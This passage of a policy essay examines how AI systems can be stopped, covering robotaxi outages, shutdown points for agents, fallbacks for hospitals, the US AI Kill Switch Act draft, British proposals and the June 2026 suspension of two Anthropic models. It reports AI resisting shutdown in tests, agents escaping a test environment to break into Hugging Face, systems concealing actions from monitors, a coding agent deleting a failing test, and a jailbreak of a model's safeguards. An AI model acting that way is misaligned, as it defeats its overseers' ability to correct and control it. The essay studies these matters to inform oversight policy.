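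The cars could handle dark traffic lights. Waymo said they crossed more than 7,000 that day, treating each as a four-way stop, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). But a car sometimes sends Waymo's staff a request to confirm its choice, and the blackout caused so many requests at once that the answers came late.

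A queue like this can form suddenly. Suppose 50 employees each need half a minute to answer a request, so they can answer 100 a minute. At 90 requests a minute, almost no car waits long. At 150 a minute, the queue grows by 50 every minute. After ten minutes, a new request has 500 ahead of it and waits five minutes. The same backlog can build up in any tier that passes an AI system's decisions to people, if the emergency also increases the number of decisions.

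As the blackout continued, Waymo had its cars pull over and park, then returned them to their depots in waves. That was a better safe state, but it took people time to arrange. According to Smart Cities Dive, the company also updated its software so that cars would cross dark intersections "more decisively". The update gave the cars more autonomy in an emergency, whereas a staged regime usually reduces it. That made sense here because the danger came from the blackout, and waiting for human approval had made that danger worse.

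Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that regulators should now demand proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake. *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (EMS1, June 2026) reported that Texas would require emergency response plans from operators after robotaxis blocked first responders. By July, the federal road safety regulator was pressing developers about the same problem (Leong, *NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances*, 2026).

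### Stopping an AI agent

Perez's fourth paradigm is agentic AI. Unlike a robotaxi, which is in one place, an agent may work across machines and services that belong to several companies. *The Law of Stop* identifies six sites where someone could stop the agent's work.

| Site | Who usually controls it | Why a halt there may not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Model provider | Other software may still carry out earlier instructions |
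| Connections to tools and services | Company using the agent | The agent's program may try another tool |
| Server running the agent's program | That company or its cloud provider | The program can start again elsewhere |
| Servers running the model | Model provider | The program keeps running, with requests already sent |
| Processors | Chip maker or regulator | Export controls cover the purchase of chips, not their operation |
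| Power supply | Utility or data centre | Logs may be lost, and effects elsewhere remain |

A halt at any of these sites leaves finished actions in place, such as emails and payments, and may leave a task half done. Suppose the logistics company's agent is moving 200 employees to new accounts. When the company cuts its access, the agent has closed 120 old accounts but opened only 90 new ones, so 30 people can't log in. It would be safer to refuse new tasks, finish or reverse the current one, and then withdraw the agent's credentials. But if the agent may be working against the company, the company has to withdraw the credentials first and have staff repair the accounts afterwards. The company therefore needs two shutdown procedures and a way to choose between them.

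Some models have resisted shutdown in controlled tests, so a stop must not depend on the model's cooperation. Companies can build such a stop because a model's output does nothing until an ordinary program carries it out, and staff can close that program's accounts or cut its connections whatever the model produces. An agent can also shut down too readily. Perez cites one that shut itself down and deleted its files because a stranger had posed as its owner. The controls should therefore verify who is giving the order without involving the agent.

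Perez also wants to limit the irreversible changes an agent can make before anyone stops it. A bank could hold certain transfers briefly before they become final, and a company could keep deleted files recoverable. These measures give people more time to act but slow ordinary work, so he would use them only for actions that could do enough harm to justify the wait.

The EU AI Act requires that people be able to halt a high-risk AI system "in a safe state", but it doesn't define a safe state. Perez examined forty sets of AI rules and found none that specify the order of a shutdown across these sites.

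### What an institution does when nobody decides

In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder recommended that computer systems refuse access unless someone has granted it, a principle they called "fail-safe defaults". Its main advantage is that mistakes get noticed, because a user who is wrongly refused access soon complains. When a system allows access by mistake, nobody may notice until someone abuses it.

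Institutions have defaults too, whether or not anyone chose them. The Federal Election Commission, which enforces American campaign finance law, has six seats and needs four votes to open an investigation or impose a penalty, so its default is to do neither. From September 2019 it had only three members, and for about nine months it could not take either step, though the law remained in force. A full commission can reach the same result by splitting evenly, since no party may hold more than three seats.

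AI developers may have a similar default. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* examined how developers' public documents allocate authority over models in internal use. The documents provide for someone to expand a model's deployment, but they don't identify who can reduce it, or who can pause or restrict the model. The companies may have such people without disclosing it. If they don't, or if the engineer on duty at night doesn't know whom to call, the model keeps running.

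A default that stops the activity works when decision-makers are absent or divided, but it is weaker against capture, because a captured agency can still renew a licence that ought to lapse. Perez discusses proposals for processors that work only while someone keeps renewing their authorisation. Stopping would then be the default, but he notes that the result would still depend on who renews the authorisation and on what evidence. Protection against capture requires a decision by someone outside the captured agency.

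Refusal isn't always the safe default for an institution, either. A user who can't open a file will complain, but when a hospital can't open the records of an unconscious patient, the patient is unable to object. Here too, the right default depends on who would suffer from a mistake.

### Do extra safeguards prevent accidents?

Institutions can also protect themselves by having several people or offices do the same job. In 1969 the political scientist Martin Landau challenged reformers who treated overlap in public administration as waste. If each office misses one problem in ten, and their errors are independent, two offices will both miss one in 100 and three will all miss one in 1,000. Landau saw the American separation of powers and federalism as redundancy on a national scale.

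The offices have to fail independently, which is hard to arrange. Suppose an AI operator has two ways to stop a system, and each fails once in 100 attempts. If the failures are unrelated, both fail together once in 10,000 attempts. If one failure in ten has a cause that disables both, such as an expired shared password, both fail together about once in 900 attempts.

Adding decision-makers also changes how often a system is stopped needlessly. Suppose three officials judge independently whether to shut down a system. Each misses a real danger 10% of the time and votes to shut down a safe system 5% of the time. How often the group makes each error depends heavily on how many officials must agree to a shutdown.

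| Votes needed for a shutdown | Real dangers missed | Needless shutdowns when safe |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 0.1% | 14.3% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| Three of three | 27.1% | 0.01% |

Nuclear reactors often use two-out-of-three voting among their sensors for this reason. A staged regime could vary the rule by tier, letting one official order a brief pause but requiring two for a full shutdown.

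The sociologist Charles Perrow was less hopeful about extra safeguards. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however well people run them, because their parts interact in ways nobody expects and are tightly coupled. In a tightly coupled system, one event follows another with little time or slack for recovery.

His leading example was the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The reactor shut down automatically within seconds, as designed, but this did not make the plant safe, because the fuel still gave off heat and needed cooling. A relief valve had stuck open and was letting cooling water escape. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators thought the reactor had too much water, so they reduced the emergency supply, and part of the core melted.

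Perrow thought such systems also need contradictory kinds of management. Because they are tightly coupled, there is no time to debate, so they need central control and rehearsed responses. But their parts also interact in unexpected ways, so people on the spot must be free to improvise. A staged regime faces the same conflict, because its rules must be simple enough to apply quickly but may not fit the emergency that occurs.

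Scott Sagan, a political scientist, looked for such problems in the history of American nuclear weapons. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he found that safety measures had themselves caused dangerous incidents. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure, probably a bear, climbing the fence. The guard fired at it and set off the sabotage alarm, which also sounded at nearby bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, the signal for nuclear-armed fighter aircraft to take off. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway.

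A group at the University of California, Berkeley, had reached more optimistic conclusions by studying organisations that do dangerous work with few accidents. Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues observed aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant. These organisations trained constantly and encouraged staff to report mistakes. In a crisis, authority passed to whoever had the relevant knowledge. On a carrier, even the most junior sailor on the flight deck could suspend flying. La Porte replied to Sagan in 1994 that the group had described how some organisations keep accidents rare, and had never claimed that good organisation could rule them out.

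Sagan's warning seems more relevant to AI at present. Carrier crews repeat the same operations thousands of times with equipment that changes slowly, and crashes are obvious. AI developers replace their models every few months and have had few serious incidents to learn from. They can still use the Berkeley group's findings for tasks that change little between models, such as withdrawing credentials or moving work to a backup. For everything else, a few simple safeguards that don't share parts are probably better than many that interact.

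### A default too unpleasant to happen

In August 2011 the United States Congress tried to force a decision by making the default painful. The Budget Control Act gave a committee of 12 members, half from each party, until late November to find at least $1.2 trillion in savings over ten years. If it failed, automatic cuts known as the sequester would follow, half to defence and half to other programmes. The threat of these cuts was meant to make Republicans compromise to protect defence and Democrats compromise to protect domestic spending. President Obama said in a debate in October 2012 that the sequester "will not happen".

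The committee had given up by then. Congress postponed the cuts by two months, and they took effect on 1 March 2013, removing about $85 billion from that year's budget. Both parties disliked the sequester, but many Republicans preferred it to higher taxes, and many Democrats preferred it to deeper cuts in social programmes.

The cuts were deliberately crude. Within each broad category, every programme without an exemption lost the same percentage, so managers had little freedom to protect their most important work. In April the aviation authority put air traffic controllers on unpaid leave, and flights ran late across the country. Within a week, Congress passed a bill that let the authority move money from elsewhere to end the leave. Head Start, which provides preschool for poor children, received no similar relief that spring, and about 57,000 children lost their places.

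The sequester reduced spending without a further vote, but it failed as a threat. Threatening a total AI shutdown to make companies or politicians prepare could fail in the same way. They might not prepare, and the shutdown might then happen anyway. Exemptions could go first to the users who complain loudest, whether or not they need the system most. Closing a failing bank is also a harsh default, but there a receiver has the staff and money to take over. A default for AI should likewise be a condition that people can live with for months, since it may last that long.

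### A hospital without its model

Dependence on AI can make a shutdown unacceptable even when it is technically easy. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organisation may keep the legal authority and physical means to stop a system but have no workable alternative to it, so that the organisation's control is mainly nominal.

The decision rule for thresholds shows how much this matters, even when the danger from the AI system stays the same. In the earlier example, an alarm that meant an 8% chance of danger didn't justify a shutdown, because the threshold was about 17%. If a good fallback reduced the harm of a shutdown from 10 units to 2, the threshold would fall to about 3%, and the same alarm would justify one. If the fallback decayed until a shutdown did 40 units of harm, the threshold would rise to 67%.

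Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, offers a way to find such problems in advance by sorting an organisation's AI dependencies into three classes. A dependency is substitutable if the organisation can switch to another model or provider with acceptable effort, degradable if it can fall back on a reduced service or one without AI, and irreducible if it can do neither. The examples come from finance, but the classes apply elsewhere.

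Consider an invented hospital that uses one model for five tasks. At two in the afternoon, the government suspends the model.

| Task | What happens at once | What the hospital needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Answering routine messages from patients | Stops, and an automatic reply gives a phone number | Staff for the phones and for checking unanswered messages for emergencies |
| Drafting notes and discharge letters | Doctors write shorter ones themselves | Templates, and a list of clinics it can postpone |
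| Ranking emergency patients by urgency | Nurses take over | Nurses who regularly do this without the model |
| Checking prescriptions for dangerous combinations | Pharmacists take over, using older software | A current drug database and enough pharmacists |
| Assigning beds | A manager works from the latest printout | Hourly copies outside the AI system |

Only the first task stops completely. The others pass to staff, who need the time as well as the skill to do them. Suppose the model drafts 300 notes a day, and each takes a doctor six minutes longer without it. The hospital then needs 30 extra hours of doctors' time every day. If postponing a routine clinic frees four hours, the hospital must postpone about eight clinics a day. It can probably do that for a week, but after a few months the delays would start to harm patients too.

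Skills are harder to replace than time. If nurses have followed the model's ranking for three years, some will never have ranked a full waiting room themselves. Shelby calls a fallback "fictional" when the organisation has closed down the manual process or let it decay, even if its records still list it. In one of his examples, a company can safely lose its customer-service assistant as long as it keeps its call centre. But much of the financial appeal of such an assistant is that the call centre needs fewer people, so the company saves money by shrinking its fallback.

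The hospital can test its fallback by working without the model for one shift a month. This costs money and may annoy staff, but it will show whether the nurses are out of practice or the drug database is out of date. It also prepares the hospital for a model that gets worse without going offline. Shelby warns that ordinary monitoring may report such a system as healthy because it still answers on time. The hospital therefore needs a threshold for accuracy as well as availability, and someone has to check a sample of the answers.

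Another model could take over some of the work. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) recommends access to at least two independent suppliers, preferably in different countries, plus an open-weight model as a fallback. The organisation should store that model's weights locally and have enough computing capacity to run it, because a hosted service can also cut off access. In June 2026, users of two Anthropic models lost access at short notice, which made this advice easier to take seriously. The equipment is expensive for a single hospital, though several could share it. A hospital would also have to test the replacement on its own tasks and check that its second supplier doesn't rely on the same underlying model as the first.

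A utility may need a physical reserve as well. A water company whose agent adjusts the pumps to save electricity can return them to a fixed schedule, which costs more but keeps the water flowing. A country that depends on desalination has a harder problem. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent diverts power away from the desalination plants, which take days to come back after the agent is stopped. Losing that much capacity is a realistic possibility, since a bloom of bacteria shut down most of Israel's desalination capacity in early September 2026. The safe state then depends on how much drinking water the country has stored, because a backup model can't supply any.

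Perez would legally require hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service during an AI interruption. A hospital, for example, would have to be able to triage patients but not to run every clinic. Rules for each sector would set that minimum. The authority that orders the interruption would need its own fallback so that it could manage the emergency without the system it had switched off.

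## Who may order a restriction: the American and British proposals

Premise 5 is that whoever has the power to restrict AI systems uses that power on good evidence and under review. A minister who restricts somebody else's AI system needs a legal power, reasons that others can check, and a court or other body that can correct a mistake. In 2026, members of the US Congress and the British Parliament proposed powers of this kind.

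*The Law of Stop* sets out four questions to ask about any power to stop a technology:

1. What can people stop, at what point, how quickly and with what side effects?
2. Who may stop it, and over whose objections?
3. What evidence justifies stopping it?
4. Whose knowledge counts when someone starts, confirms or contests the decision?

The questions are easy to answer for an escalator, which anyone may stop without an expert's opinion. For an AI system, even the last question is hard. A hospital may be the first to notice that a model has started recommending the wrong doses, but it can't inspect the model. The provider can, but it loses money if the model has to be switched off.

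### What stopped harmful AI systems

Perez studied the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. He set aside 80 of its 1,480 incidents to develop his method. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then independently classified the other 1,400. Perez settled their disagreements using rules he had fixed beforehand and his own judgement. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

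In 972 of these, about 80%, nothing interrupted the system. The other 241 stopped for various reasons:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 |
| An order from a government agency or the executive | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting it off | 34 |
| An automatic cutoff inside the system | 32 |

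The last group is the smallest and the closest to a kill switch. Microsoft's decision to take its chatbot Tay offline in 2016, within a day of its first racist posts, belongs to the first group.

The database collects things that went wrong, so it is unlikely to include dangers that someone quietly averted. The 80% figure therefore doesn't mean that four out of five attempts to stop AI fail. Perez also doesn't count a withdrawal as a stop if it came after the harm was complete. This excludes the case of a Californian shopping mall that took its security robots off patrol within days after one ran into a small child in 2016.

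Perez then asked what could have stopped the 972 systems that kept going. In 340 cases, someone had the means to stop the system but did not use them. In the other 632, a stop was possible but something was missing, usually the legal authority to carry it out or compel it. For physical harm and for agents, the technology was usually missing instead.

| | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
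|---|---|---|---|
| All 632 incidents | 506 | 126 | 80% |
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Harm to society | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Harm from false or abusive information | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| Systems that don't act as agents | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| Systems that assist a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Agents, including vehicles and robots | 5 | 30 | 14% |

The overall 80% depends heavily on one coding rule. Perez counted deepfakes and similar content on platforms as a legal gap because he thinks the main thing missing is a duty to remove them. Claude's explanations mention this rule in 331 of the 506 cases. Without those 331, legal gaps would outnumber technical ones by only 175 to 126. Perez acknowledges that many of the cases involving such content could count as technical. A reader who thinks the real problem is that nobody can reliably detect it in advance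 could code them that way and reverse the result.

The coding was also uncertain. The two models initially agreed in 80% of the retained incidents on what stopped the system, but in only 60% on whether a stop was feasible. Perez rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed and changed the coding of five.

The figures for agents matter most for a staged regime, because an order to stop a system achieves nothing if nobody has built a way to stop it. But they come from only 35 incidents. Of the 30 in which technology was missing, 15 involved vehicles, eight robots and six software agents. Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system that resisted being stopped. The study gives some reason to require companies to build a way to stop their systems before anyone needs it, but it can't show how often an order would work against the software agents that worry legislators most.

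### What existing laws allow

Perez also examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI. Seven contain a binding requirement about stopping: the EU AI Act, a Californian law on labelling AI content, two Korean laws, two sets of Chinese rules and Vietnam's AI law.

The share is low partly because the total of forty includes 13 American state laws on companion chatbots, none of which requires a stop. Counting them as one entry would make the result seven out of 28. The forty also include voluntary standards and company policies, which have no legal force. The survey leaves out laws on particular activities, such as driving, under which officials can already act. In 2021, for example, California's vehicle regulator suspended Pony.ai's driverless testing permit. The gap is mainly in the law on general-purpose systems, where it is large. No American law written for AI lets an official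 halt a system in operation.

Only three of the seven provide for stopping a running system, and they give the power to different people. Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must build in a way to stop it. The organisation using the system must suspend it if it finds reason to think the system presents a risk. No public authority can operate the stop itself, but the European Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. It can fine a company that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

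In Korea, the head of any central government agency can request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. Whoever receives the request must comply unless there is good cause to refuse. But the science minister can only recommend that companies build a shutdown function, so an agency might request a shutdown that the company cannot carry out. Vietnam's law assigns the duties more clearly. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and the authorities can also require a suspension.

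Most of these laws are weak on the third and fourth questions. They often let the regulated company decide whether it has reached the threshold for stopping, and the evidence nearly always comes from that company. Airlines also depend on manufacturers for information about their aircraft, but they employ their own engineers, and independent investigators examine accidents. A bank that uses an AI model generally has no comparable way to check the provider's account.

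Perez would give users of AI systems more influence. They could see how the provider tested the system. They would report serious incidents to the regulator and the provider at the same time, whereas the EU AI Act requires them to tell the provider first. If a user provided credible evidence, the regulator would have to evaluate the system and give a reasoned decision by a deadline. He also wants outside evaluators to have an enforceable right to inspect models and challenge the results. This would give officials better evidence, as long as they had the expertise to judge it.

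### Who would come under the AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9917. According to Perez, it is the first American proposal to give a public authority power over an AI system in operation. California's legislature had passed a bill in 2024 that would have required developers to be able to carry out a full shutdown, but the governor vetoed it. H.R. 9917 was before a House subcommittee at the beginning of October, and it will lapse unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

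The details below come from a draft dated 13 July, which the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu published. Perez cites several clauses of the introduced bill, and his account matches the draft except that he lists throttling among the actions the government could order and the draft doesn't. The difference probably has little effect, because the draft also lets the government order other proportionate actions.

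A company comes under the draft if it meets three conditions:

- It operates an AI system whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power, at the market price of cloud computing, or a product that incorporates one.
- It makes that system available to others through a hosted service or something similar.
- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

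Someone interviewed by TechTarget expected few companies to reach the $500 million revenue threshold. The threshold spares small businesses, but revenue is a poor indicator of danger. A new company could train a very capable model and give customers access to it long before earning that much. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update the definitions every year, which might close this gap. The draft also exempts anyone who operates or supplies a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

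Covered companies would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, end users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary would have 90 days after the law passed to put these duties into a rule. The department's voluntary standards on how to shut a system down would be due 90 days after that, so companies might have to build the capability before they had official advice.

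### Graduated measures, but only after an incident

One clause of the draft comes close to a staged regime. When writing the rule, the Secretary must consider requiring companies to prepare graduated measures for use when there is evidence of a credible risk. These include throttling the system, disabling a capability, suspending the system, shutting it down, and moving the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary must also consider whether such measures could disrupt critical infrastructure.

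The draft bill only requires a Secretary to consider a graduated response and a rule that companies be able to throttle their systems, and the Secretary could reject both. It also sets no thresholds for moving from one measure to the next. However, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), the announcement from Lieu's office, describes the bill as establishing the graduated response and requiring companies to be able to throttle their systems.

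The emergency power itself begins later. The Secretary could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- an AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- it does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- it conceals a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
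- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which the draft calls a loss-of-control scenario

Only the second kind requires anyone to suffer harm. In this respect the draft is better designed for early warning than most of the laws Gomez and colleagues examined, because a system's behaviour can justify an order before there are victims. But even an alarming test result cannot justify one, and neither can a report that users have bypassed a model's safeguards.

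Some supporters describe a broader power. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the bill would let the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The draft applies the credible risk standard only to the measures that companies might have to prepare. The announcement also presents the bill as a response to the suspension of two Anthropic models in June. That suspension followed a reported method of bypassing safeguards, which alone would probably not have been a covered incident.

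Waiting for an incident makes sense because a power to act on mere risk is easier to abuse. Rasser's ladder would let an agency act before any incident, but would guard against abuse by requiring it to check the reported threat first. The Kill Switch Act requires an incident but no independent check that one has happened. A better design would combine the two approaches, allowing a mild, brief restriction for a credible risk but a shutdown only for a confirmed incident. The decision rule for thresholds supports this design, because a mild restriction does less harm if the alarm is false.

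### Would the Hugging Face break-in count?

The sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) linked the two events, and the sponsors said the bill would address the problems behind the break-in. However, the draft is dated eight days before the disclosure, so its definitions can't have been written in response.

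They fit the incident awkwardly. The draft excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking or provoking a system to find its weaknesses, and the draft limits the term to tests in a controlled environment. OpenAI's agents had left their controlled environment by the time they reached Hugging Face, so the break-in itself was probably not red-teaming. But the draft doesn't define "other structured testing", which might cover the break-in because OpenAI was running a structured test throughout.

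The break-in doesn't count as a loss-of-control scenario if the exclusion applies to everything a system does during a test. It could count if the exclusion applies only to what happens inside the test environment, because OpenAI didn't intend its agents to attack another company. The second interpretation makes better sense, but a company facing large fines would have a strong reason to argue for the first.

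OpenAI mainly blamed an internal model, and it is also unclear whether the draft covers internal models. The draft applies to companies that make "such technology" available to others. A court might interpret that phrase to include every large model a covered company owns, or only those that customers can use.

Some exclusion for testing is necessary. Developers look for deception and resistance to shutdown by trying to provoke them, and they would have a reason to stop looking if they risked a government order each time they succeeded. Congress could protect honest testing and still cover a break-in like this one by ending the exclusion as soon as a system affects anything outside the test environment. It could also state plainly that the law covers models in internal use.

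The reporting deadline is also a problem, because companies would have 15 days after learning of a covered incident to tell the Secretary. OpenAI found evidence of its link to Hugging Face on 20 July, so it could have waited until 4 August to report. The Secretary might hear sooner from the victim or the press, but an emergency power shouldn't depend on that.

### The order and its review

The Secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Consultation might catch a technical mistake, but it offers little protection against a politically motivated order because all these officials serve the same president. The draft also sets no standard of proof.

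An order would have no end date, and a company that received one would have to carry it out as soon as practicable. The company would also have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, which is valuable because investigators may need them to find out whether the order was justified. It would have to notify users where it could and confirm to the department that it had complied. The department would then check by audit, inspection or other means.

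The company could object, but the order would stay in force while it did:

| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| The company asks the Secretary to reconsider | 48 hours from the order |
| The Secretary decides | Five days from the request, after which silence counts as refusal |
| The company asks the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order | 60 days from the order |
| The court decides | No deadline |

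It makes sense in an emergency to act first and hear objections afterwards, but the Secretary, who gives the order, is also the first to review objections to it and can defeat one by ignoring it. A stronger rule would make the order lapse if the Secretary failed to answer within five days. A court could still correct a mistake, but a company might lose weeks of business first, and judges would struggle to assess the Secretary's evidence without a standard to measure it against.

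The draft gives only the company a right to these reviews. A hospital that lost its model would receive a notice if practicable, but the draft gives it no right to explain that the shutdown was endangering patients. Perez found the same weakness in existing laws, which make little use of what users know.

Fines could reach $20 million a day for disobeying an order and $2 million a day for breaking the other rules. A company at the revenue threshold could owe a year's revenue after disobeying for 25 days. A company earning $50 billion a year from its models takes in about $137 million a day, so it might find disobedience cheaper than a shutdown. The department would have to hold a hearing before imposing a fine, but it could also ask the Attorney General to take the company to court.

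The Secretary would have to report to Congress on each order, including the determination behind it, but the draft sets no deadline. It also exempts the non-public information that companies submit from freedom of information laws. Secrecy is reasonable for details that would help attackers, but it makes the report to Congress especially important, since outsiders might have no other way to judge whether the Secretary had good evidence.

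### The British proposals

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, with help from the campaign group ControlAI. According to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*, the amendment would let a secretary of state shut down a data centre or an AI system that posed a catastrophic risk to people's lives, essential services or national security. It would also require data centre operators to install the equipment needed for a shutdown and hold regular emergency exercises.

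The government would have to give operators as much notice as possible, and operators could challenge the decision in the High Court. Before restarting, a data centre would have to take measures against the danger and begin monitoring for further incidents.

Unlike the American draft, the amendment would allow a shutdown before any incident. It would also apply to the servers on which a model runs, which no law in Perez's survey covers. That could help if the company running the model couldn't or wouldn't stop it. But a data centre may also host hospital records or a bank's payment system, and shutting it down would take those offline too. The power also couldn't stop a model that British customers use through servers in another country.

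Eleven MPs from more than one party supported the amendment in the spring of 2026, while the bill was going through Parliament. The government had not endorsed it. Britain still had no binding AI law in July, according to *The Law of Stop*.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, had already proposed a broader approach in September 2025. It concluded that the government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis" and that companies' voluntary commitments were fragile. Nathan Gevao's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, published by the law firm Burges Salmon, summarises the centre's plan, which is modelled on Britain's approach to biological security. The government would gather information about threats, require proportionate precautions, rehearse its response with AI companies and have strong legal powers to use in an acute incident.

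Those powers would let the government demand information from AI companies, direct what they do and, if necessary, restrict access to their models. Companies would have to report serious incidents. The think tank wanted these measures in the AI bill that ministers had promised but not published.

The three proposals answer Perez's questions differently:

| | AI Kill Switch Act (July draft) | UK amendment | Centre for Long-Term Resilience |
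|---|---|---|---|
| What can the government stop? | A large company's AI system, or access to it | A data centre or an AI system | Access to a model, and other company activities |
| Who gives the order? | Secretary of Homeland Security | A secretary of state | The government |
| On what evidence? | A covered incident has occurred | A catastrophic risk | An acute incident or crisis |
| Whose knowledge counts? | The company's and the department's | The government's, with a court challenge by operators | The government's, with reports and information from companies |

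The think tank's plan is the least specific, but it deals best with the fourth question. Officials who have practised with the companies and seen their incident reports are more likely to recognise a real emergency. The plan would also be useful in years when nobody needs to shut anything down.

### Objections to a government switch

The Washington Examiner opinion essay *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) objects to the idea of a kill switch. It treats the usual scenario, in which a rogue AI disables air traffic control and locks out its operators, as science fiction.

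Attackers could target the switch, as they did the shutdown controllers at the Saudi petrochemical plant. An attacker who forged a government order could disrupt every hospital and company that depends on the model. Perez warns that every additional person with authority to stop a system gives attackers someone else to impersonate.

This objection applies more strongly to the British amendment than to the American bill. Under the American bill, the department would send an order to the company, whose staff would carry it out, and would have no remote control over the model. Companies that run a model as a hosted service generally have some way to switch it off already. The British amendment would require new shutdown equipment in data centres, and each installation would need protection. In both countries, companies should confirm an order through a separate channel before acting on it.

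A harder objection is that a developer can't switch off an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The American draft targets companies that provide access through a service, so it might not cover a developer that only publishes weights. The Secretary must consider how companies release their weights when updating the definitions, but a new definition can't recall copies people already have. The British amendment could stop an open model in a British data centre, but not a copy on somebody's own computer or in another country.

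Supporters can defend the power without claiming that it would reach every model. Connor Leahy, ControlAI's US executive director, called the American bill "a great step in the right direction" and said the risk of human extinction from superintelligent AI needed more work. A power over the largest hosted services would still cover many of the systems that hospitals, banks and utilities depend on. But it could also encourage people who want to avoid the rules to switch to open models, so governments can't rely on it against determined criminals.

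A third objection comes from Klaassen and Frazier's *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026), which warns that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use such switches, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. The Kill Switch Act specifies fairly clearly who would use them and partly specifies what they would shut off. The criticism is most convincing on the question of when a shutdown would be justified.

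The draft defines loss of control especially broadly, requiring only that a system pursue a goal its developer or operator didn't intend, even if they could easily correct it. If a coding agent deleted a failing test so that its program appeared to work, the Secretary could call this a covered incident even if an engineer restored the test within a minute. The order would have to be proportionate, which should rule out a shutdown in such a trivial case, but a company couldn't predict what the Secretary would consider proportionate. A hostile official could also find a covered incident at almost any large developer. Congress could reduce the problem by limiting the definition to cases where the people responsible can't reliably correct the system or where serious harm is likely.

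Lieu's office cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported requiring developers to have a guaranteed ability to shut down their systems. As the announcement describes it, the question was whether companies should have this ability, so a voter could support the requirement and still distrust the official who would decide when to use it.

Supporters also argue that reliable controls would help the industry. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, compared them with brakes, which let people drive faster. He expects developers with good controls to win customers in areas where mistakes are more serious. His argument is plausible for the technical ability to stop a system, which a hospital or bank would value, but less convincing for the government's power to order a stop, which gives customers another reason to worry about losing the service.

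Lieu makes the best argument for that power, which is that the government needs "the clear authority and process" to stop a dangerous model. In June it stopped two models without clear authority or process, using an export law that his office called an awkward fit. Even if Congress rejects the bill, future governments could therefore still restrict AI under laws written for other purposes, without having to find that an incident had occurred or report their reasons to Congress.

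## A restriction without a staged regime: the suspension of two Anthropic models in June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which were the same model with different safeguards. *The Law of Stop* reports that Fable 5, the public version, diverted requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers could use it. The US government stopped both models, and Anthropic had taken them offline worldwide by the night of 12 June. This is a hard case for premise 5, because officials were responding to a warning about a dangerous capability but had no agreed threshold, tiers or procedure.

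### From a phone call to a shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a jailbreak, a method of getting past a model's safeguards, and told Anthropic. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the jailbreak on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day, adding that other companies' models worried him too. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

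Relations between the government and Anthropic were already bad. In February the government had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, after the company insisted on contract terms that barred using its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. A few weeks before the June order, the White House learned that a foreign company it linked to the Chinese Communist Party had access to an earlier Mythos model. The White House says it threatened Anthropic with export controls. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company withdrew the access without any such threat (*They screwed us*, 2026).

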